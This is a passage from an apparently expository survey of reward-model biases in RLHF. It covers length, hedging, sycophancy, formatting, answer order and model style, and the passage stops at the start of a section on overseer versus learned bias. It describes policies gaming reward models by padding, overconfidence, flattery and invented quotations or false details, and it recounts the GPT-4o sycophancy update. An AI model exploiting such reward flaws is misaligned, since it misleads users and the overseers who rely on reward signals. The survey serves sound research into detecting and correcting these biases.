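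By their theorem, either condition generally leads to a nonzero weight, unless the spurious difference is a multiple of the core difference plus unrelated noise. In that case the two terms cancel and the weight is zero. For example, a reward model that measures correctness perfectly gives no weight to length if length carries no information beyond correctness.

The cancellation fails if the reward model's reading of the core feature is imperfect. If that reading contains unrelated noise of variance σ², the numerator becomes σ² × E[Δs], so the spurious feature gets more weight as the noise grows. The third premise therefore matters even when the overseer's verdicts depend only on the substance.

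Adding more training pairs from the same source does not remove the weight on surface features, because that weight depends on averages over the source, not on sample size. Moya and colleagues divide the error on new data into a part that shrinks as the dataset grows and a part that does not shrink, which is caused by the change in the data. In one experiment, they trained a small neural network on artificial data and reversed the spurious correlation in the test data. Accuracy stayed near 25 per cent however many training pairs they added.

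They also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby only correlated with quality. The model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on data like its training set, 74 per cent when the researchers suppressed the correlation and 64 per cent when they reversed it. The researchers knew which features were spurious in these synthetic tests, but in real preference data such features are usually entangled with the ones that determine quality.

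### What optimization does to the correlation

A reward model can use length without doing harm. In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, weight on a spurious feature affects performance only if that feature's average changes between training and use, and it lowers performance only if the change is in the wrong direction. The fourth premise is that training a policy against the reward model causes such a change.

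In the example with the 70 per cent length cue and the 65 per cent estimate, a reward model that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss adds log(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85 points, for being the longer answer and log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62 points, for seeming correct. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, optimization with β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of a long answer, relative to an otherwise equal short one, by about 30. It multiplies the odds of an answer that seems correct by only about 12.

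Raising the accuracy of the correctness estimate to 85 per cent increases the bonus for seeming correct to 1.73 points but leaves the bonus for length at 0.85. The reward model now scores a shorter answer that seems correct above a longer one that seems wrong, but when two answers seem equally correct, it still gives the longer one a higher score. The policy therefore still has an incentive to lengthen its answers, and as it does so, length stops being a sign of correctness.

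In some tasks, responses with better surface features may also be better in substance. For example, the easiest way for a policy to write a longer proof may be to fill in the missing steps. A strong KL penalty or a short training run may also stop the policy from moving far from its ordinary responses. Which flaws the policy exploits depends largely on what it writes before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the first flaw a policy exploits is generally one that it already produces and that the judge often accepts. Length and tone are likely candidates, because a language model's ordinary responses already vary in both. A feature that the policy almost never produces may stay harmless for a long time, even if the reward model greatly overvalues it.

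## Length

Researchers have measured length more thoroughly than any other surface feature in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, judged by people. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter policy against it. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

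*A Long Way to Go* measures how much of the gain in reward came from longer responses by sorting responses from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards within each group. A policy that had only learned to write more would show no gain within groups. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so the within-group share of the gain was about 2 per cent. That share was 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where responses were already close to the maximum length. The WebGPT figure is based on few comparable responses because training changed the lengths so much. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 15 per cent.

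Longer responses could still be better ones. Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models used in place of human judges preferred responses from the policies trained on length alone to those of the starting policy 56, 59 and 64 per cent of the time. Training against the learned reward models gave 58, 58 and 63 per cent, so rewarding length alone worked about as well by this measure.

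The judges did not simply choose the longer text. When the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting policy and kept the longest, the kept responses won only 48 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT and 52 per cent on RLCD, although they were longer than those from length-only training. Length-only training also did worse without the KL penalty, winning 53 and 51 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to describe more to make its responses longer.

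The reward models favoured length much more strongly than the verdicts did. The longer response won only 56 to 63 per cent of pairs, yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The reward models gave nearly equal scores to the two responses in most training pairs. When they strongly favoured one, it was usually the longer one, even when the verdict had favoured the shorter one.

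Balancing the training pairs by length did not reliably help. The correlation fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD, and accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points on all three. On Stack, however, the policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote shorter responses than the starting policy, and the judges preferred its responses to the ordinary policy's 57 per cent of the time.

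Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency in a reward model trained on conversations that people had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. In a plot of 4,000 outputs, the model's scores rose with length, but the plot can't show whether the longer outputs were also better.

### From a slight skew to doubled summaries

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in its data on summaries of Reddit posts, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, the policy's summaries were about twice as long as before, and much longer than either kind in the data.

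They had hoped to prevent such exploitation by averaging five reward models, each built on a base model pretrained from a different random seed. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, but all five gave higher scores to longer summaries. The verdicts covered only summaries of ordinary length, and the models extrapolated in the same direction beyond that range.

On another task, the reward model judged whether a summary was consistent with a news article. The policy soon learned to write shorter summaries and leave out numbers. A short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could contradict the article.

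### Reward models that penalize verbosity

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for several biases. The oldest, released by the open-source project OpenAssistant in 2023, builds on the language model DeBERTa. Three come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training process, but one is based on Llama with 8 billion parameters and the other two on Qwen with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fifth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The Skywork model based on Llama led the leaderboard of RewardBench2, the successor to RewardBench, and the other three recent models were close to the top.

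For most of the biases, Fein and colleagues take questions with known answers, write versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as length or an expression of doubt, and check whether the reward model's choices change. They then look for the feature inside the model. They average the model's internal activations over answers with the feature and over answers without it, and the difference between the averages gives a direction p, scaled to length one. Before the model computes its score, they remove the part of each activation h that lies along this direction:

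h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the bias shrinks and accuracy holds, the model's preference depended largely on that direction.

The length test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. A language model attempted each question 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores answers on correctness should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the expanded version.

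| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to incorrect one | Prefers verbose correct answer to incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, so its score of 83.7 per cent came from favouring the longer text. Removing the length direction lowered the score to 46.6 per cent. The four recent models favoured shorter answers. AllenAI's model preferred the wrong answer on 19 per cent of questions when the correct answer was concise, and on 44 per cent when it was verbose. Removing the length direction raised its accuracy to 75.5 per cent when the correct answer was verbose, and left it about the same when the correct answer was concise.

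An overseer could reasonably prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one for a school arithmetic problem, but could not reasonably prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The rewriting prompt required only that the final answer stay the same, so the rewriting may have introduced mistakes into the explanations, which could justify part of the drop. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. This is plausible, but they did not train the same model with and without the curation, and the older and newer models differ in many other ways.

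### Why zero correlation is the wrong target

The models that penalize verbosity in mathematics still tend to give longer responses higher rewards on RewardBench2. The rank correlations between reward and length are between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four recent models, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations alone don't show whether length itself raises the reward, because the better responses in that benchmark may also be longer.

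A correlation near zero can be just as misleading, because the model may still have a length bias. Fein and colleagues also had the reward models score 64 ordinary answers to each GSM8K question. Within a question, the recent models' correlations between reward and length were between −0.02 and 0.03, but the same models lost 8 to 25 percentage points of accuracy when the correct answer was verbose. The ordinary answers probably varied much less in length than the rewritten ones, and a policy in training can produce answers with lengths outside the ordinary range.

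The correlation between length and score also depends on whether the responses answer the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions, Fein and colleagues found that the five models' correlations averaged 0.32 in absolute value when they pooled responses to different prompts, but only 0.10 within prompts. The pooled figure partly reflects arbitrary differences in score between prompts, because the Bradley–Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N selection and GRPO, which also compare responses to the same prompt.

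Even among answers to the same prompt, the right correlation between reward and length is not always zero, because some questions need long answers. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where they expect users to want detail, with the question of what makes garlic spicy, where a direct answer will do. The ordinary reward model they trained on WebGPT had an accuracy of 62.2 per cent and a correlation with length of 0.51. Balancing the data by length lowered the correlation to −0.11 and the accuracy to 59.1 per cent. A method that separates the reward into a length part and a quality part gave a correlation of −0.07 and an accuracy of 57.9 per cent.

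Their own method learns from the prompt how much length should count:

reward(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length score(x, y)

This reward model reached 63.2 per cent accuracy with a correlation of −0.02. It was over five points more accurate than the method that separates length from quality, although their correlations were almost the same. An overall correlation can be near zero either because length doesn't affect the scores or because it affects them differently for different prompts.

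Bu and colleagues also divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones. The ordinary reward model was wrong on 19 per cent of the first group and 64 per cent of the second. Balancing raised the first error rate to 44 per cent and lowered the second to 37 per cent. But the researchers divided the pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, not by what the questions called for. A reward model that favours length will therefore tend to do well on one group and badly on the other, whatever users wanted.

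The overcorrection carried over into training. The policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote responses less than half as long as the ordinary policy's. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred them in 25 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 45 per cent. The policy trained with the prompt-dependent reward won 37 per cent of its comparisons against the ordinary policy and lost 28 per cent. Its responses were on average 13 per cent shorter, so any bias toward length in GPT-4o's judgments is unlikely to explain why it won more often than it lost.

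Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined what the extra length contains. They model a judge's view of quality as the sum of two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, which do not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the response is given the instruction. (Entropy alone would be a poor measure of useful content, since random words are very unpredictable.)

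With GPT-4 as the judge, a response pasted three times lost to the original more often than it won, as did a response filled with unrelated details. Asking for a detailed response raised the win rate to 66 per cent, and asking for a concise one lowered it to 16 per cent. GPT-4 therefore seems to have rewarded added information more than added words.

Hu and colleagues also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed responses, which averaged 1.2, 3.2 and 4.1 respectively. All ten models ranked the detailed responses first and the concise ones last. The researchers call this length bias, but the human judges in the same study also preferred detailed responses to concise ones. The models' ranking may be right, and the test cannot show otherwise because it changed length and information together.

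### Length-controlled win rates

Developers often compare policies by their win rate on AlpacaEval, the share of instructions on which an LLM judge prefers the policy's response to one from a reference model. If the judge favours length, a policy can raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length. Removing the length term estimates what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long. For example, if the regression puts the log-odds of a win at 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from extra length, the raw win rate is 69 per cent and the length-controlled win rate is 57 per cent.

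The regression cannot show whether a judge preferred a longer response for its length or for what the extra text added. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 three style instructions and comparing the results with human judges' choices.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Raw win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
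| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates differed from the human ones by 3 to 5 points, and the correction increased the gap to between 7 and 24 points. This is a hard case for the method, because the instructions changed length and content together. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that length control had earlier improved agreement with human preferences. It may work better for ranking different models than for judging how much one model should write.

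Their alternative is to compare each response with a reference response from the same length range, such as 200 to 400 words. With this matching, GPT-4's win rates were within about one point of the human win rates for all three instructions. But the human win rate of the concise responses rose from 11 to 30 per cent because the reference responses were now short too, so the comparison no longer showed whether a short response was enough.

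Length also appears to explain less of the improvement from training in matched comparisons than in the early results on reward. Hu and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model before and after DPO and found that its responses grew from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points against the usual references and by 7.0 points against references of matched length, so most of the improvement remained.

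Length control corrects an average over many prompts. Fein and colleagues point out that the correction may not hold for an individual prompt, which is where best-of-N selection operates. Length control also adjusts only for length. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, the policy became overconfident, which a length-controlled win rate is not designed to detect.

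## Confident tone, agreement with the user, and formatting

Confidence is harder to test for than length, because a sound overseer wants it to depend on whether the answer is right. Fein and colleagues start from an ideal order for four versions of an answer:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

A hedged wrong answer ranks above a direct wrong answer because the hedge warns the reader to check. This ranking can also reward a policy for hedging when it is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, the overseer gives a correct answer 1.0 if confident and 0.8 if hedged, and a wrong answer 0 if confident and 0.3 if hedged. A policy with probability p of being right has an expected score of p for a direct answer and 0.3 + 0.5p for a hedged one, so hedging scores higher on average whenever p is below 60 per cent. If a reward model instead takes off the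 same number of points for every hedge, the direct answer has the higher expected score at any p, so the policy never gains by hedging.

### Hedged answers and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", using the same five reward models as in their length tests. The questions came from GSM8K, the academic test MMLU, a mixture of reasoning tasks called BigBench, and PlausibleQA, which pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers. The ranges below give the lowest and highest results across the four sets.

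| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong one | Prefers hedged correct answer to direct wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 points |

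All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. The only exception on an individual dataset was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which chose the hedged version 63 per cent of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The four recent models lost more accuracy than the one from 2023, so progress on benchmarks did not reduce this loss. On GSM8K, the Skywork model based on Llama chose a direct wrong answer over a hedged correct one about 73 per cent of the time. That preference would be unjustified, even though a hedge about school arithmetic might well irritate an overseer.

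The penalty for hedging barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. When the same Skywork model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version on at least 93 per cent of questions in every set. When it got the ranking wrong, the figure was still at least 87 per cent. The penalty is therefore close to a fixed deduction, under which a policy gains nothing by hedging.

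Confidence can also take the form of an explicit rating. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from RewardBench, with a prompt that explained the 0-to-10 scale. They drew high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. When two copies of a response differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently gave higher scores to the copy with the high rating, even if RewardBench marks that response as worse. The models chose the worse response much more often when it had the high rating and the better response had the low one.

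Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no such ratings, so the reward models are unlikely to have learned from verdicts to prefer a 9 to a 2. They may have carried over a preference for confident wording, or simply for high numbers. Fein and colleagues used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead, because some of their models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first and which confidence label it scored highest when attached to that answer. If the models assigned confidence sensibly, they would favour "high" more often on questions they could answer. The rank correlation between ranking the correct answer first and favouring a higher confidence label was 0.35 for the Skywork model based on Llama, 0.27 for AllenAI's, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two based on Qwen, and zero for DeBERTa.

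The policy appears to learn the preference for high ratings. Leng and colleagues asked language models to rate their own confidence on multiple-choice questions. The ratings were spread out before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards. When the researchers themselves trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, accuracy generally improved, but stated confidence became a poorer guide to it.

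Human raters respond to tone as well. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers mark errors in the responses without seeing the instructions. The researchers annotated a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, probably because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

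Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This does not show whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings or good responses seemed assertive. The missed errors are stronger evidence, since they show that tone affected a judgment that should have depended only on the facts. A reward model trained on such judgments could learn to favour assertively stated errors just by accurately predicting what its overseers would decide.

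### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. According to Fein and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that reward models often scored responses that agreed with the user higher than correct ones.

A reward model can be right to agree with a user, because the user's opinion is evidence about the answer. When AllenAI's reward model got a question wrong by itself, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer in 70 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the question set. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly without help. They then added a line such as "I think the answer is X" to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model scored the suggested answer highest.

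| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The first column should be zero and the second 100 per cent. DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right and wrong suggestions. AllenAI's model almost always accepted a correct suggestion, but it abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one in more than half of cases. It did this most often on GSM8K, in 76 per cent of cases, even though each of those questions has a single provable answer.

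Models must have guessed the right answer to some of the questions that passed the filter. A model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will get 70 per cent right, and one in seven of its correct answers will be a guess. If it gave way on all of those guesses and nothing else, its rate would be about 14 per cent, which is below the lowest in the table. The weaker a model is, the more of its rate could come from guesses, so DeBERTa's 63 per cent is hard to interpret.

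The test covers only one narrow form of sycophancy, in which the user proposes an answer to a factual question. Users saw a broader form in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. That May, the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in offline evaluations and in small trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy.

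In that case the users' ratings may themselves have favored agreement, without any error by a reward model. OpenAI's account does not measure how much each change contributed.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

RM-Bench pairs correct responses with wrong ones in varying styles and reports three scores. In Normal pairs, both responses have the same style. In Easy pairs, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in Hard pairs, the wrong response does. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three.

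*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports scores for three reward models. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, scored 86.7 per cent on Easy, 71.5 on Normal and 45.7 on Hard. FsfairX, with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.4, 75.7 and 49.8. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, led RewardBench in December 2025 and scored 92.8, 79.7 and 52.4. The largest model was the most accurate at every level, but all three scored about 40 points lower on Hard than on Easy. Greater size seems to have made the models better at judging substance without reducing the influence of style. The 70-billion-parameter model also scored 96.6 per cent on RewardBench, so a high score there is weak evidence of how well a model performs when style favours the wrong answer.

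In one of their examples, the prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One response is short and correct. The other is longer, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false response −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. These scores are almost equal, and by the Bradley–Terry formula they imply a 50.4 per cent chance of preferring the false response. Best-of-N selection would still choose it over the correct one, because it picks the response with the highest score, however small the margin.

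RM-Bench changes several elements of style together, so researchers have to edit them one at a time to learn which ones matter. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied bold text, lists, emojis and similar features in *From Lists to Emojis*. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did the same for the Skywork model based on Llama in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They had three language models rewrite responses to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible, and measured the average change in reward. They used two sets of prompts, a broad mixture and a set of requests for how-to guides.

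| Feature | Change in reward, broad mixture | Change in reward, how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Links | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Openings such as "Sure" | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emojis | −2.20 | −1.48 |

On the broad mixture, bold text was the only feature with a clear positive effect. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested also gave much higher scores to bold text, and lower scores to exclamation marks and emojis. Formatting biases can therefore raise or lower scores, and a policy trained against the Skywork model would be rewarded for avoiding emojis.

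Lists made no difference on the broad mixture but added 2.30 points to how-to guides, enough to turn an even choice into a predicted 91 per cent preference for the version with a list. A list can help a reader follow steps, so part of this preference may be justified. The experiment does not show how much, because it did not check whether a list made each guide easier to follow.

Comparisons of unedited responses can give a different impression. Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX chose correctly in 91 per cent of RewardBench pairs when the better response had more exclamation marks and in 71 per cent when it had fewer. FsfairX may have learned to favour exclamation marks, unlike the Skywork model. But responses with many exclamation marks also differ in other ways, and one group of pairs may have been harder to judge.

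### Searching for biases nobody has listed

The tests so far can find only biases that a researcher has already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the suspicion as well. They wrote 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or asking the assistant's opinion of a politician, and had a language model generate user prompts for each. The search then ran separately on each topic:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
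2. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt with their scores, and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. It does not know that the aim is to find biases.
3. A rewriting model adds a proposed feature to existing answers with minimal other changes.
4. The reward model scores both versions, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, says which it prefers.
5. The search keeps features that do best on two counts, raising the reward and putting off the judge. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the process returns to step 3.

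For a feature A, the two measurements are

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

Feature A counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero and J(A) is below one half. After five rounds, the researchers checked the remaining candidates on new prompts with three different rewriting models, removed near-duplicates by hand and discarded features that people would not find undesirable. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 met both conditions with statistical significance.

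The strangest feature was three spaces between words instead of one. On questions about politics, this raised the Skywork model's reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriting model, while the judge preferred the version with extra spaces only 2 per cent of the time. None of the original answers had this spacing. The search reached it because one answer contained a typing error, which led to the proposal "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". That feature and its first variation, repeated words, both lowered the reward, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised it.

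The effect of triple spacing varied greatly by topic. It added 2.4 points when users wanted confirmation of a conspiracy theory and subtracted 3.7 when they wanted a workplace email. The effect was clearly positive on 11 of the 20 topics and clearly negative on 7, but it averaged only about 0.07 points, so a test that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

Made-up quotations also raised the reward, by 1.1 to 1.3 points, when users asked about invented events. In one case, a user asked whether an update to a video game had secretly allowed players on different systems to play together. In the original answer, the assistant said it couldn't verify this, and the rewritten one added a made-up quotation from the game's developer. The researchers suspected a more general preference, so they had the rewriters add specific but false details of any kind. This raised the reward by 2.5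 points, but the judge preferred the false version in only 16 per cent of pairs.

An invented quotation makes an answer worse in substance, so it is more than a surface feature. When a reward model rewards one, it fails the second half of the two-way test, in which the substance gets worse and the score should fall. Specific details usually accompany knowledge, so a reward model that cannot look anything up may reward them. The four-way order for confidence has the same problem here, because an honest "I can't verify that" scores lower than a confident invention.

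Several other findings involve subtler kinds of agreement. When users sought support for a conspiracy theory, the reward rose if the answer praised their vigilance as responsible scepticism or encouraged them to keep gathering evidence. A test that checks only whether the response endorses the user's claim could miss both.

The method can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. The judge's preferences can also be wrong, or at least debatable. One of the 10 confirmed biases was toward suggesting that believers in conspiracy theories see a mental health professional if the topic was causing them distress. The judge usually preferred answers without this advice, but some overseers would approve of it. The edits can change more than intended. Presenting TikTok ideas in long paragraphs, a candidate bias that failed the final test, raised the reward by 6.4 points with one rewriting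 model but by only 0.3 and 1.0 with the other two, so most of the first effect probably came from something else in the rewrite.

To see what the search might miss, the researchers planted biases based on three features that a simple program can detect: openings such as "Certainly", section headers and lists. For each feature, they added a fixed bonus to an ordinary reward model's score whenever the feature was present, and subtracted the same amount in a second copy that stood in for the judge. They also added random noise to both. Then they checked whether the language model in step 2 proposed the planted feature.

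It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The researchers take this as a sign that it was not relying strictly on the scores. It may have proposed openings and headers partly because they are familiar features of AI responses, so the test may overstate how well it would detect an unfamiliar one. Success was highest when a good share of the answers had the feature and a good share did not. Each setting had only 10 trials, and the test did not cover the later rounds of variation, which matter for rare features, as the triple spacing shows. With the total number of candidates fixed at 320, five rounds found more and stronger biases than three, and three did better than one, though the researchers ran each version only once.

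Invented details are a more serious concern than triple spacing, because language models already produce them. Models practically never produce triple spacing, so it may never affect a policy.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation is tested twice, by adding the supposed feature to the lower-scoring response and by removing it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the reward changed as predicted in both tests for about 45 per cent of the trained model's explanations, compared with 38 per cent of GPT-4o's. Plausible explanations were therefore wrong, or at least incomplete, more than half the time.

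He and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses to identify six ways in which RM-Mistral-7B might be exploited: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, adding related topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. A reward model may therefore favour assertive wording and penalize "I'm not entirely sure", yet still reward a hedge that looks like a calculation. One example adds "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy", although nothing in the question supports that range.

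### Answer order and the styles of particular models

An LLM judge that reads two responses together can favour whichever comes first. The reward models in this section score each response separately, so they cannot have that bias, but they can be sensitive to the order of options within a prompt. Fein and colleagues put the correct answer in each position of a multiple-choice list and compared the reward models' accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 15 to 28 percentage points for DeBERTa and from 1 to 17 for the recent models, depending on the questions.

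The bias remained when the options appeared in an ordinary sentence ("The answer is either…"). DeBERTa favoured the last option and the others favoured the first. The Llama-based Skywork model was 24 points more accurate on GSM8K when the correct answer came first than when it came last, but the gap was at most about 3 points on the other three sets. A policy trained against it might learn to pick early options in mathematics but show little sign of this elsewhere.

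Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. For a language model m, they measured how probable it finds a response, using the average log-probability per byte of text, and then subtracted the median of the same measure for nine other models:

Δs(m) = s(m) − median of s over the other models

The subtraction matters because all language models assign high probability to plain, common phrasing. A high value means the response is especially typical of m. The researchers computed this value for ten language models on 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and correlated it with the rewards. The average strength of the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model, but it reached 0.37 for one combination, which corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation in the ranking of rewards.

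In the most consistent result, all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to reward the styles of language models whose output is common in their training data. But the correlations could also reflect quality, if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tends to assign good responses higher probability than the other language models do. The results for Llama 2, released in 2023, are harder to explain by quality alone. DeBERTa gave higher scores to text typical of the two Llama 2 versions (correlations of about +0.15), while the Skywork model based on Llama gave such text lower scores (about −0.2).

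The results also do not fit a simple preference for text like that of the reward model's own base model. The smallest Skywork model gave slightly lower scores to text typical of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model it was built on.

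## Whether the bias comes from the overseer or from the reward model

A reward model that overrates lists may have learned to do so from overseers who overrate them. Label bias is a preference in the overseer's verdicts for a surface feature such as lists. Learned bias is whatever the reward model adds to that preference. In one case, a slight skew towards longer summaries in the data led to summaries of twice the length. More careful verdicts should reduce label bias but may not reduce learned bias.

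Developers can separate the overseer's bias from the reward model's by giving both the same pairs of responses, edited to differ in only one feature. Suppose a sound overseer would choose the version with a list in 50 per cent of pairs, the actual overseer chooses it in 65 per cent, and the reward model scores it higher in 80 per cent. The reward model is then 30 percentage points above the sound overseer, with 15 points coming from the actual overseer (label bias) and the other 15 from the reward model (learned bias).

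In practice nobody knows the first of these figures, so the test measures learned bias better than label bias. Overall rates can also hide disagreement, because an overseer and a reward model that each choose the list half the time may choose it for different prompts. Researchers therefore also have to compare the choices pair by pair.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but cannot create one, so any systematic bias in the reward must come from the overseer's verdicts. But the paper deliberately sets aside limited data and limited model capacity, the conditions under which a reward model is most likely to learn a bias of its own.

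### Five features, edited one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, by which they mean making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

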